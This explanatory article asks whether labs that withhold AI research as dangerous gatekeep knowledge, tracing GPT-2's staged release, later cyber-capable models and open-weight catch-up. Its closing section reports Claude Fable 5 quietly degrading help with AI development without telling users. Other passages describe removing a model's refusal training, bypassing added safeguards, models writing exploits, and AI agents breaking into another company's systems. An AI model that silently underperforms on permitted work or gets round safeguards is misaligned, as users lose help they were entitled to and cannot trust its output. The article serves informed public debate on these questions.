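# Does withholding AI research as dangerous let large labs gatekeep knowledge and evade scrutiny?

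## What AI labs withhold as dangerous, and the dispute over GPT-2

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes practise hazard-based withholding, which means keeping back a model, method, dataset or test result because, they say, its release would make serious harm easier. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with a text generator named GPT-2, and Anthropic did it in 2026 with a far more capable system, Claude Mythos Preview. The reasoning resembles that of a biologist who leaves the recipe for a dangerous virus out of a paper.

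Academics and independent researchers have objected since 2019 to labs withholding research as dangerous. They worry about gatekeeping, in which one party controls who may learn, use or study something. A lab that declares its own work too dangerous to share also decides who may examine that claim. One can share this worry without believing that everything should be open.

### What a developer can keep back

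A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text, and its developer can publish or withhold many separate things. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts them into three overlapping groups: access to the model itself; components that help others analyse its risks, such as training data and evaluation results; and components that help others build a copy, such as the technical paper, training code and configuration settings. Access to the model can include its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. Someone with the weights can run the model without first paying to train it, as someone with only the code would have to.

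Developers can release some parts of a model and withhold others, so "released" or "withheld" rarely describes a model fully. What outsiders can still do with the model depends on which parts are missing.

| Layer kept back | What an outsider can still do |
|---|---|
| Existence of the result | Nothing aimed at it; nobody can question a decision they do not know about |
| Paper describing the method | Learn that the result is possible, and guess at the route |
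| Training details (settings, logs) | Attempt a copy with settings from similar published work |
| Training data | Assemble a substitute, without knowing how closely it matches; tracing a bias to its source becomes guesswork |
| Code | Rewrite it from the paper, with no sure way to tell a flaw in the method from a slip in the rewriting |
| Weights | Put questions to the model if the developer hosts it, but not look inside it or keep a fixed copy |
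| Use of the model | Read the developer's account and its chosen samples |
| Test results | Run new tests if the model is available, but not compare them with the developer's own |

Outsiders can sometimes work out details that a lab withholds. Solaiman notes that a testing tool from EleutherAI, an open research collective, made it possible to infer the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models from their answers alone. This worked because OpenAI let people query GPT-3 over the internet. By contrast, only the developers could study Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher when the companies announced them. In such cases the public sees examples that the developer picked, which may show little about the system's general abilities or biases.

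Firms give several reasons for keeping parts of an AI system closed, including fear of misuse, competition, and legal constraints such as copyright and privacy law. According to Solaiman, developers may withhold components used for risk analysis because of concerns about intellectual property, consent or privacy, and those used for replication because of concerns about competition, intellectual property or misuse.

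A single act can serve all of these purposes. A company that withholds a dataset of web pages slows both spammers and commercial rivals who want to build the same model, and it avoids an argument with the people who wrote the pages. The stated reason may be sincere, since a company can have several sincere reasons at once. Outsiders see only the act, but they can at least ask whether the stated reason fits what was withheld. Fear of misuse is a much stronger reason to withhold weights that anyone could use to produce spam than to withhold the results of a bias test.

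### Terms used in the debate

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as working instructions for a weapon. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to spread falsehoods, but the definition still applies because the weights and code it withheld worked. Working knowledge is hard to take back once it is released.

Staged release means publishing progressively larger or less restricted versions of a model. Between releases, the developer watches for misuse and studies possible harms. This depends on keeping the unreleased versions secure. Stability AI first released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted version in 2022, but according to Solaiman the weights leaked 12 days later.

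Releasing a model with open weights makes its trained parameters public, so anyone can run and study it without the developer's permission. Researchers want that independence, but it also creates the risk. In a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, OpenAI said it had shut out hackers who had used its models, and argued that it could not have done so if they had been running the weights on their own hardware.

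Trusted access, a middle option between open and closed release, lets people or organisations use a withheld model or dataset once the holder or an intermediary has vetted them. Solaiman considers such restrictions useful but imperfect, because users can share passwords, screens or the files themselves. She also observes that the developer still makes the critical decisions, so trusted access does not remove the concentration of power.

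### GPT-2, February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small San Francisco laboratory, announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on the text of 8 million web pages, gathered from links on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three points from users. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could continue fairly coherently for a page or more, although it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water. OpenAI judged about half of its outputs on familiar topics reasonable.

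OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of GPT-2 and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It feared that people could use the model to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, and listed misleading news articles, online impersonation, fake social media content, spam and phishing as possible misuses. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work and publish it, but said that its strategy would limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but set no date for releasing the full model.

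Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that selected news outlets got limited access to a demonstration version of GPT-2 before the announcement. Academics had no such access in February.

In May OpenAI switched to staged release and what it called partnership-based sharing. It published a 345-million-parameter model, up from 117 million in February, and gave the two larger versions to partners in AI and security research. (OpenAI later restated the three smaller sizes as 124, 355 and 774 million.) It also published part of the training data and many sample outputs from all four sizes, so that people without the full model could work on detecting its text. One reason it gave for the May release was that many others could already train a system of similar ability.

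OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August. Its announcement named four academic partners. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. Cornell's researchers found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had first selected the samples, as a propagandist might, so the 72 percent reflects human selection as well as the model's output. OpenAI also said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 since February.

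### The re-creation by two recent graduates

None of those groups had published a full-size model, but Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published one two days after the August post. WIRED reported that they were 23 and 24 and had recently finished master's degrees in computer science at Brown University.

Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that they built their model from the published code of Grover, a similar text generator from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They changed its training objective to match GPT-2's and left most settings alone. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well, then removed near-duplicates, very short documents, pages in other languages and everything from Wikipedia, which many tests of language models draw on. OpenAI had never published its filtering rules, so they could not tell whether theirs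 matched. They wrote to the GPT-2 team several times to clarify details and got no answer. OpenAI told WIRED that the researcher they contacted receives a lot of email and that its policy team had been monitoring a separate address.

The computing for the copy of GPT-2 would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google supplied it free. The copy predicted text about as well as the original on most test datasets. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told WIRED that nobody had yet had time to test the copy properly, and that it seemed slightly weaker than the full GPT-2, judging by the published figures.

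The replication lag, the time between a withheld result and its reproduction by others, was therefore about six months in public and shorter in private. Gokaslan and Cohen concluded that many other interested people could do the same, since neither of them had worked on language models before. Their conclusion is fair for GPT-2, but they had help that later imitators might lack. OpenAI had published the method and the smaller models, another team had published reusable code, and a large company had paid for the computing. Replication is harder when the developer also withholds the paper.

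Their reason for publishing was partly defensive. Cohen told MIT Technology Review, for *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best available tools for detecting their own text. But Connor Leahy, an independent researcher who also replicated the model, did not release his copy. He recounts in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he trained a model of the same size in about a week on a cluster of Google's AI chips. According to *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, he had meant to release it in open defiance of OpenAI. He decided to keep it private after talking with OpenAI and other researchers.

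### The full release and the later quarrel over it

OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5 November 2019, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI explained its decision in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. Readers in Cornell's survey had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, so the added risk looked small. The Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It conceded that it could not know of every threat and that determined actors could build such models without its help.

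The absence of misuse is weaker evidence than it looks for either side. Critics can take it as a sign that the danger was never serious, but defenders can answer that the full model was not public during the months in question, so people had little chance to misuse it. Evidence from the smaller versions is relevant only to the extent that they resembled the full model, which by August they largely did.

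OpenAI continued to withhold some of its work on GPT-2 after releasing the full weights in November 2019. In Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), Gokaslan says that OpenAI never released the dataset or any of the training code. The substitute dataset that he and Cohen made, OpenWebText, was downloaded about 1.2 million times in February 2023 alone. It had also been important in the development of RoBERTa, a Facebook language model on which OpenAI based the detector it published in November 2019 to catch GPT-2's text. OpenAI's own countermeasure therefore benefited from the work of people who had got around its secrecy. Once anyone could download the full weights, fear that people would misuse GPT-2 no longer explained much about why OpenAI kept the data and training code closed, although it might still have worried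 that they would help someone build a larger model.

People who were at OpenAI at the time still disagree with the company about what the episode meant. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a 2025 post, presents GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" that came from an older belief that very powerful AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Nolan reports that Brundage, who had since left the company, rejected this account. He said that no such belief had motivated the decision, that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it. He feared that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution. His objection has some force, since the February 2019 post bases its case on spam, impersonation and false news, which don't require a sudden leap in AI. But by 2025 OpenAI had moved close to its early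 critics' view of how large the danger was.

### What the critics said in 2019

According to CSET, many machine-learning researchers at first saw the withholding of GPT-2 as a bid for publicity that harmed academic openness, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it as an attempt to set norms, even if this particular model was not especially risky.

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the online AI magazine The Gradient, argued there for releasing GPT-2 in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear and biological weapons, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs, and placed GPT-2 among the deceptive ones. Society has to restrict destructive technologies, he argued, because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. Deceptive technologies lose most of their power when people know what they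 can do. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs, he wrote, because few people knew that photographs could be doctored. Photoshop has done limited damage despite being widely available for decades, because everyone has heard of it.

Zhang added that refusing to publish would not work by itself, because others would rediscover the result within years or even months. He also argued that open code lets researchers verify extraordinary claims. He accepted a short delay before the release of an especially deceptive tool, if the developer committed to a specific date. He was right about replication. His comparison with Photoshop is weaker, because OpenAI was partly worried about volume, and readers who know that fake reviews exist still have to find the honest ones among them. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply also published in The Gradient, argued that fake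 media had never been so easy to produce.

In the weeks after the announcement, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, criticised how OpenAI had decided to withhold the model, but left open whether withholding it was wrong. EFF argued that OpenAI had weighed the risks of publishing but not the risks of hinting at a danger while refusing access to the evidence.

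Part of the criticism concerned the few institutions that already dominated frontier research because it needed so much computing power and data. Private laboratories also had commercial reasons to keep their code and datasets to themselves, but researchers expected one another to publish, which discouraged secrecy. Google had released BERT, an earlier language model, in full less than six months before, and this set off a wave of further work. EFF feared that if a respected laboratory cited safety to break the custom of publishing, other large companies would think it acceptable to do the same, and research would become an arms race between corporate giants. It asked OpenAI to at least give academics access to the full model.

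EFF also objected that outside researchers could not use the withheld model to measure its risks or look for ways to reduce them, while powerful actors could rebuild it for themselves. OpenAI had published a bulleted list of possible misuses, which EFF did not regard as a serious risk assessment, and journalists who had tried the model were writing about a robot apocalypse. The partnerships that began in May partly answered EFF's objection and produced measurements, but OpenAI chose the partners.

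EFF also doubted that any single research organisation could judge the ethical and policy effects of its own work objectively and completely. It wanted independent researchers from public and private institutions to agree on a process for doing so, and it asked laboratories to consult widely until one existed. OpenAI's later experience gives this doubt some support. After two years of offering models such as GPT-3 through a controlled interface, it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

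EFF's sharpest criticism was of the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had used for its decision. The term comes from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the vendor privately, and keeps the flaw secret only until the vendor has fixed it. EFF pointed out that OpenAI had given no date or plan for release. No vendor could fix the problem either, because the weakness lay in the public's readiness to believe what it reads, and the public needed to know about the danger to prepare for it. EFF argued that waiting would increase the risk, because powerful institutions would reproduce the work while public understanding lagged behind.

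Part of EFF's argument proved too strong. OpenAI did release the full model nine months later, and researchers used the interval to measure how convincing its text was and to build detectors. But by November nobody had fixed the underlying problem, as a software vendor does when it patches a flaw. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which OpenAI itself considered too low for use on its own; in August it had suggested that a working system would need at least 99.9 percent. OpenAI ended the secrecy because the extra danger looked small and misuse had not appeared. EFF's comparison therefore holds on the point that matters most for later cases, which is that the developer alone decides when to release a model if there is no fix to wait for.

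Three objections to withholding emerge from EFF's post, and none depends on how dangerous GPT-2 was. First, withholding concentrates knowledge, because people can then study advanced models closely only at the few firms able to build them. Second, it lets the firm decide what counts as dangerous, even though the firm has a stake in the answer and others bear many of the consequences. Third, it prevents testing by people the firm doesn't control and can't stop from publishing, so the public has to take the firm's word about both the danger and the safeguards.

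## The case for withholding

EFF's three objections hold whether or not a model is dangerous. Defenders of withholding start from the danger, and argue that publishing a harmful model is harder to undo than withholding a harmless one. A developer can release a withheld model later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but cannot recall a published one once other people have copied the files.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this loss of control in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer watch for misuse, shut out a user, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Users can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3,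 an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The altered model refused less and still performed most of its normal tasks.

Defenders of withholding add that an attacker may need to succeed only once. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the example of a drone attack on an oil facility. The drone can strike many points and reach each by many routes, so the owner has to guard them all.

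On this view, a delay is useful if defenders can prepare during it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that protect important software. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker could use, before malicious actors had a comparable model. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair, so this number shows only how much defenders could have gained from the delay.

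### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe, then at Oxford, ask whether publishing research increases or reduces its misuse. A paper on synthetic speech can help a fraudster imitate a voice, but it can also help a bank detect the imitation. The effect of publishing it depends on how much it helps each of them.

The case for withholding research depends largely on who would have had the knowledge anyway. Publication helps attackers little if they could make the discovery themselves or get it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe insist on considering all likely attackers, not only the strongest. A state that spreads disinformation may employ researchers who could build a text generator unaided, but many smaller groups could not. Publication also helps defenders little if they could make the discovery themselves. Facebook, for example, has many AI researchers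 and would probably have worked out a relevant result without reading about it.

Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude this argument because every laboratory could use it to excuse itself. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, adds that other groups may not make the same discovery, and that restraint tends to spread by imitation. These are good reasons for the field to adopt a rule, but weaker evidence that one laboratory's restraint will achieve much, because a laboratory that holds back while its rivals publish does not protect people for long.

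Attackers also have to be able to apply what they read. Some publications contain everything they need, while others are useful only to people with money and expertise. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication helps most in a "Goldilocks zone", among people capable enough to use a result but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the laboratory publishes:

- A new idea mainly helps skilled groups that had narrowly missed it.
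- Code helps less skilled people, since experts could rewrite it from the paper.
- Weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

Hagendorff cites Pluribus, a program that beats professional poker players, as a case of partial release. Its developers published an outline of the algorithm but withheld the code to avoid harming online poker.

Cheap, capable models can bring more people into the Goldilocks zone. Kumari reports a test in which Anthropic gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws, one in the Chrome browser. The model combined them into a working exploit, a program that uses flaws to break in. This took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40. Anthropic presumably used skilled staff, so the test doesn't show that a novice could do the same.

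Finally, publishing a danger helps defenders if it leads more people to work on the problem, if an adequate defence is possible, and if that defence can reach everyone who needs it at a bearable cost. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's whole lock system. Some knowledge has almost no defensive use. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan build bombs, though centrifuge designs are no help in building better bunkers.

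### Why software security may be a poor guide

OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure" came from software security, and so did many of its critics' arguments. The University of Washington team that published the text generator Grover reasoned that malicious actors would build one anyway and that defenders needed one to study. Shevlane and Dafoe think this reasoning often works for software, but for reasons specific to software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers may also find the flaw without help, since finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

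Much of the AI misuse that people feared in 2020 exploited social habits. Criminals had used synthetic speech to imitate a company's chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, made a similar point about written text in The Gradient, in his 2019 reply to Zhang. His example was astroturfing, or faking popular support. People had spotted fake comments in favour of repealing US net-neutrality rules because the wording was almost identical, but GPT-2 could produce any number of different ones. Zelikman considered several ways for people to adapt and found a serious drawback in each. Verifying every user of a website would threaten anonymity, and reading only people one already trusted would formalise echo chambers. GPT-2 was worse at imitating longer posts, but few people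 want to write an essay each time they comment, and better models would catch up.

Shevlane and Dafoe see two difficulties with detecting machine-made text or speech automatically. Attackers can use a published detector to learn how to evade it. When Grover's developers filtered its articles through their own detector, the articles that got past it were harder to catch, unless the developers retrained the detector on many of them. Even a detector that works may be impractical, since one for faked voices might have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag genuine callers.

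Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software security research does. They base this on examples and did not measure how often it happens.

Defenders of withholding have a better argument for Mythos Preview than they had for GPT-2, because Mythos Preview attacks software, which vendors can patch. When GPT-2 was withheld in 2019, EFF complained that no vendor could patch the public's credulity. A model that finds flaws in many programs at once could give attackers more openings than vendors can close in the usual few weeks, so it makes sense to let vendors start first. This reasoning supports a limited delay, and the developer should be able to say which repairs it is waiting for.

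Repairs also carry risks. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes in the browser's code before users receive the update. An October 2026 report in *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the open model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A capable open model thus makes the delay between writing a patch and installing it more dangerous, and Shevlane and Dafoe's favourable view of software disclosure depends on that delay being short.

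### What people disagree about

Under the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 set of principles for responsible AI, researchers should restrict access when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety, but they should also keep AI research open to all. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) use this conflict to ask why reasonable people reach different conclusions. They suspect that most of these people share the same values but disagree about the facts.

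People disagree about the size of the risks. Malicious use may be catastrophic, but restraint can leave a few wealthy research groups and nations in control of AI. People also disagree about whether restraint works. Sceptics expect another group to publish soon, while defenders reply that even a short delay can be enough to build protection. A third disagreement is about what future systems will need. If far more dangerous models are coming soon, laboratories have reason to practise restraint on models that hardly require it.

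Zelikman's case for withholding GPT-2 relied heavily on this last belief. He thought GPT-2 would make the internet worse without breaking it, and valued the episode as low-stakes practice. He also hoped withholding the model would give lawmakers time to respond. He expected someone to put a copy online within a few months, and two recent graduates did so that August. He said he would have preferred a fixed delay to indefinite withholding if he had thought lawmakers and researchers could deal with the consequences in any set period.

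By 2026, some models could build exploits on their own, which made Zelikman's belief about the future look more plausible than it had in 2019. Whether restraint works still depends on how long a withheld ability stays rare.

### How long the head start lasts

It took about six months for someone to replicate GPT-2 publicly. For recent systems, the best evidence of this delay comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which shows roughly how soon an ability becomes available to everyone.

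Epoch AI made such a comparison in May 2026 using its Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This method is lenient, because Epoch counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of many random redraws of the test results. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

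AISI tested only cyberattack skills, using 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws, and a set of simulated computer networks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and a model from nearly seven months earlier on the networks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

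The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's general ability was similar to that of a closed model released in December 2025, and its cyber ability to that of one released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged closed models by about six months in general ability and about four months in cyber ability.

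| Published | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, 6 under the stricter rule |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
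| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber ability | About 4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

These figures can't be averaged together or read as a trend. They cover different skills and models, and the organisations use different criteria for when an open model has caught up. Some average the gap over months, while others measure it for a single model. The rise from four months in May to six or seven in October therefore doesn't show that open models fell further behind.

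The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Epoch suggests that developers of open models may tune them harder to public tests. It also warns that leading laboratories don't always release their best models, and its index can include only models with enough public test results. The figures may therefore miss some of the withheld models at issue, in which case the true lag is longer.

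AISI cautioned that its estimate could not predict when open models would match Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had shown unusually large gains in cyber ability in April. In July the two government institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to release the model's weights later that month. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a few tests. Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code on the target using any of 41 flaws in Chrome's code, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average. But it completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts.

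GLM-5.3 came closer in August. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights, saying that it had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more safeguards. Z.ai released them on 28 August. In Anthropic's tests, according to Kumari, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for Chrome flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. By that measure, the replication lag for Mythos Preview was between four and five months. Epoch's cyber index gives a longer lag of six or seven months, which would put GLM-5.3 level with models from before Mythos Preview appeared. Both results can be right, since a model may match another at one kind of exploit but trail it across a wider range. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has its own release policy to defend, so its comparison needs independent confirmation.

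Z.ai's two-week pause slightly supports Hagendorff's claim that restraint spreads. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, says in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that they know of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying a delay in releasing open weights on safety grounds. But Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards Z.ai added, succeeding in 64 to 100 percent of attempts.

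Withholding may itself lengthen the lag. A developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, and US officials have accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is weaker at exploits than its rivals. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, a model that few people can query is harder to copy.

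A short lag weakens the claim that withholding protects people. Uren drew that conclusion in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* in June 2026, when the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance were warning organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. "Moot" is too strong, since a lag of four to seven months is long compared with the weeks many patches take. But it is short for an organisation with old equipment and few technical staff. An opponent of open release told The Next Web for *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. That is a reason to fear open release, but also to doubt that a short delay would give a hospital enough time to prepare.

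The same figures weaken the charge that withholding gives a firm a lasting monopoly. If rivals reach the same scores within months and publish their weights, academics can study a comparable model without permission. But the leading firm usually has a newer model by then, so it can keep a lead of several months indefinitely. The firms catching up are also large. CAISI put Z.ai's market value at $65 billion in July 2026. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes to run, too much for ordinary computers. Outsiders also can't use a rival model with similar scores to check whether a firm has described its own withheld model accurately.

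### What defenders concede

Supporters of withholding grant that open models also help protect people. Fasano and colleagues say defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3's abilities. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights.

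Shevlane and Dafoe analyze only security, leaving out economic growth, scientific progress and civilian control of science. They accept that the benefits of openness in those areas may outweigh any harm to security. They add that openness lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are working on, which people need to hold them accountable. Hagendorff concedes that withholding makes results harder to confirm or refute, and that a laboratory may use it for marketing, for instance by showing its work only to chosen colleagues or journalists. He also lists concentration of power as a side effect of letting people use a model only through its owner's servers.

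Those who defended withholding in 2019 and 2020 did not want companies to make these decisions alone. Zelikman admitted that large corporations and governments, which might gain most from misusing GPT-2, could build their own version, and he doubted that the field could fully regulate itself. He asked for laws, and thought OpenAI should contract with some non-profit institutions to give them the model for specific research. Whittlestone and Ovadya worried that laboratories would cite the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. They proposed that established institutions govern publication decisions, as specialist bodies in biology classify microorganisms by risk. Hagendorff proposed a state agency for AI, and wanted researchers, journal editors and independent committees to share the responsibility until one existed.

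## The objection that withholding concentrates knowledge

Critics who worry about concentration point out that a lab can still use a result it withholds. Suppose a lab discovers a better way to train models and withholds the method as dangerous. Its researchers train the next model with that method, study the model and find another improvement. Outsiders who want to work on the new improvement must first rediscover the old method. After several rounds, the lab has a series of results that build on one another, and outsiders can't start from the latest without the earlier ones.

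Withholding also shapes what outsiders study. Academics work with what they can get, which may be an older model, a smaller one, or a hosted service that returns answers but not weights. They can study those answers, but only the firm's employees can study how training produced them. This follows from which parts of the model the firm publishes, whether or not the firm intends it.

Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, made an early version of this objection in February 2019, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-2. VentureBeat reports that she called OpenAI's approach counterproductive. She said it hurt students and academic researchers in marginalised communities, who had the fewest resources. She also said it did little to stop malicious people from replicating the model, because OpenAI's paper and much related work were already public.

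Anandkumar's two claims are consistent if the main obstacle to copying a model is money. Otherwise, a model that malicious people can easily copy is one that students can copy too. A government could easily pay for the computing needed to copy GPT-2, but a student usually couldn't, and Gokaslan and Cohen depended on Google's help. But the price also stops a spammer with little money, so her claim about who is harmed by withholding is stronger than her claim that it gives little protection.

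### How concentrated AI research is

The latest broad figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much computing power the leading developers use.

| Measure | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 87 of 95 from companies, 1 from a university, 5 from joint projects, 2 from others | Stanford HAI |
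| Training code for those models | Withheld for 80, open source for 4 | Stanford HAI |
| Ownership of AI computing power, end of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold 71%, up from 63% in early 2024 | Epoch AI |
| New AI PhDs in the US and Canada, 2024 | 63% went to industry, 32% to academia | Stanford HAI |
| AI papers, 2024 | 68% from academia, 11% from industry | Stanford HAI |
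| The year's 100 most-cited AI papers | 6 from industry in 2024, down from 19 in 2022 | Stanford HAI |

Companies dominate model development far more than they dominate publishing. Epoch selects its list of notable models by hand, for technical advances, historical importance or many citations, so the list doesn't include every model. Advancing the state of the art usually takes a lot of computing power, which favours rich developers.

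Figures for chip ownership overstate how much computing power the leading laboratories control. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use from cloud companies, which also rent to many other customers. By Epoch AI's middle estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, or roughly 36 percent of Stanford HAI's worldwide total of 17.1 million. These estimates are rough, and the one for DeepMind alone ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million. The laboratories' share may also rise, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled.

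The figures on researchers are less one-sided than critics might expect. The number of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada rose 22 percent from 2022 to 2024, and Stanford HAI found that all of the growth went to academia. Companies therefore hired about as many new PhDs in 2024 as in 2022, and their share fell from the 77 percent that Boston reports for 2022 in *AI in Academia*. These figures cover only where people go when they graduate, and a company can still hire away a professor later.

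Industry's falling share of the most-cited papers is consistent with the claim that firms now publish less of what they learn, but it is weak evidence because rankings of recent papers change as citations accumulate. The count of six also seems to exclude papers that firms wrote with universities, since Google alone contributed to seven.

### Claude Fable 5's limits on AI development

In June 2026 Anthropic limited how much its newest model would help others develop AI, citing safety. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted organisations. The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguard classifiers that flag requests in areas Anthropic considers dangerous. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

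Anthropic treated AI development differently. It explained this in Fable 5's 319-page system card, the report in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage. Fable 5 would give less effective help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were systems for the first and largest stage of training, software that spreads training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic would not notify users or switch them to another model. It would weaken the help by altering the user's request, adjusting the model's internal activity as it answered, or retraining a small part of the model. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

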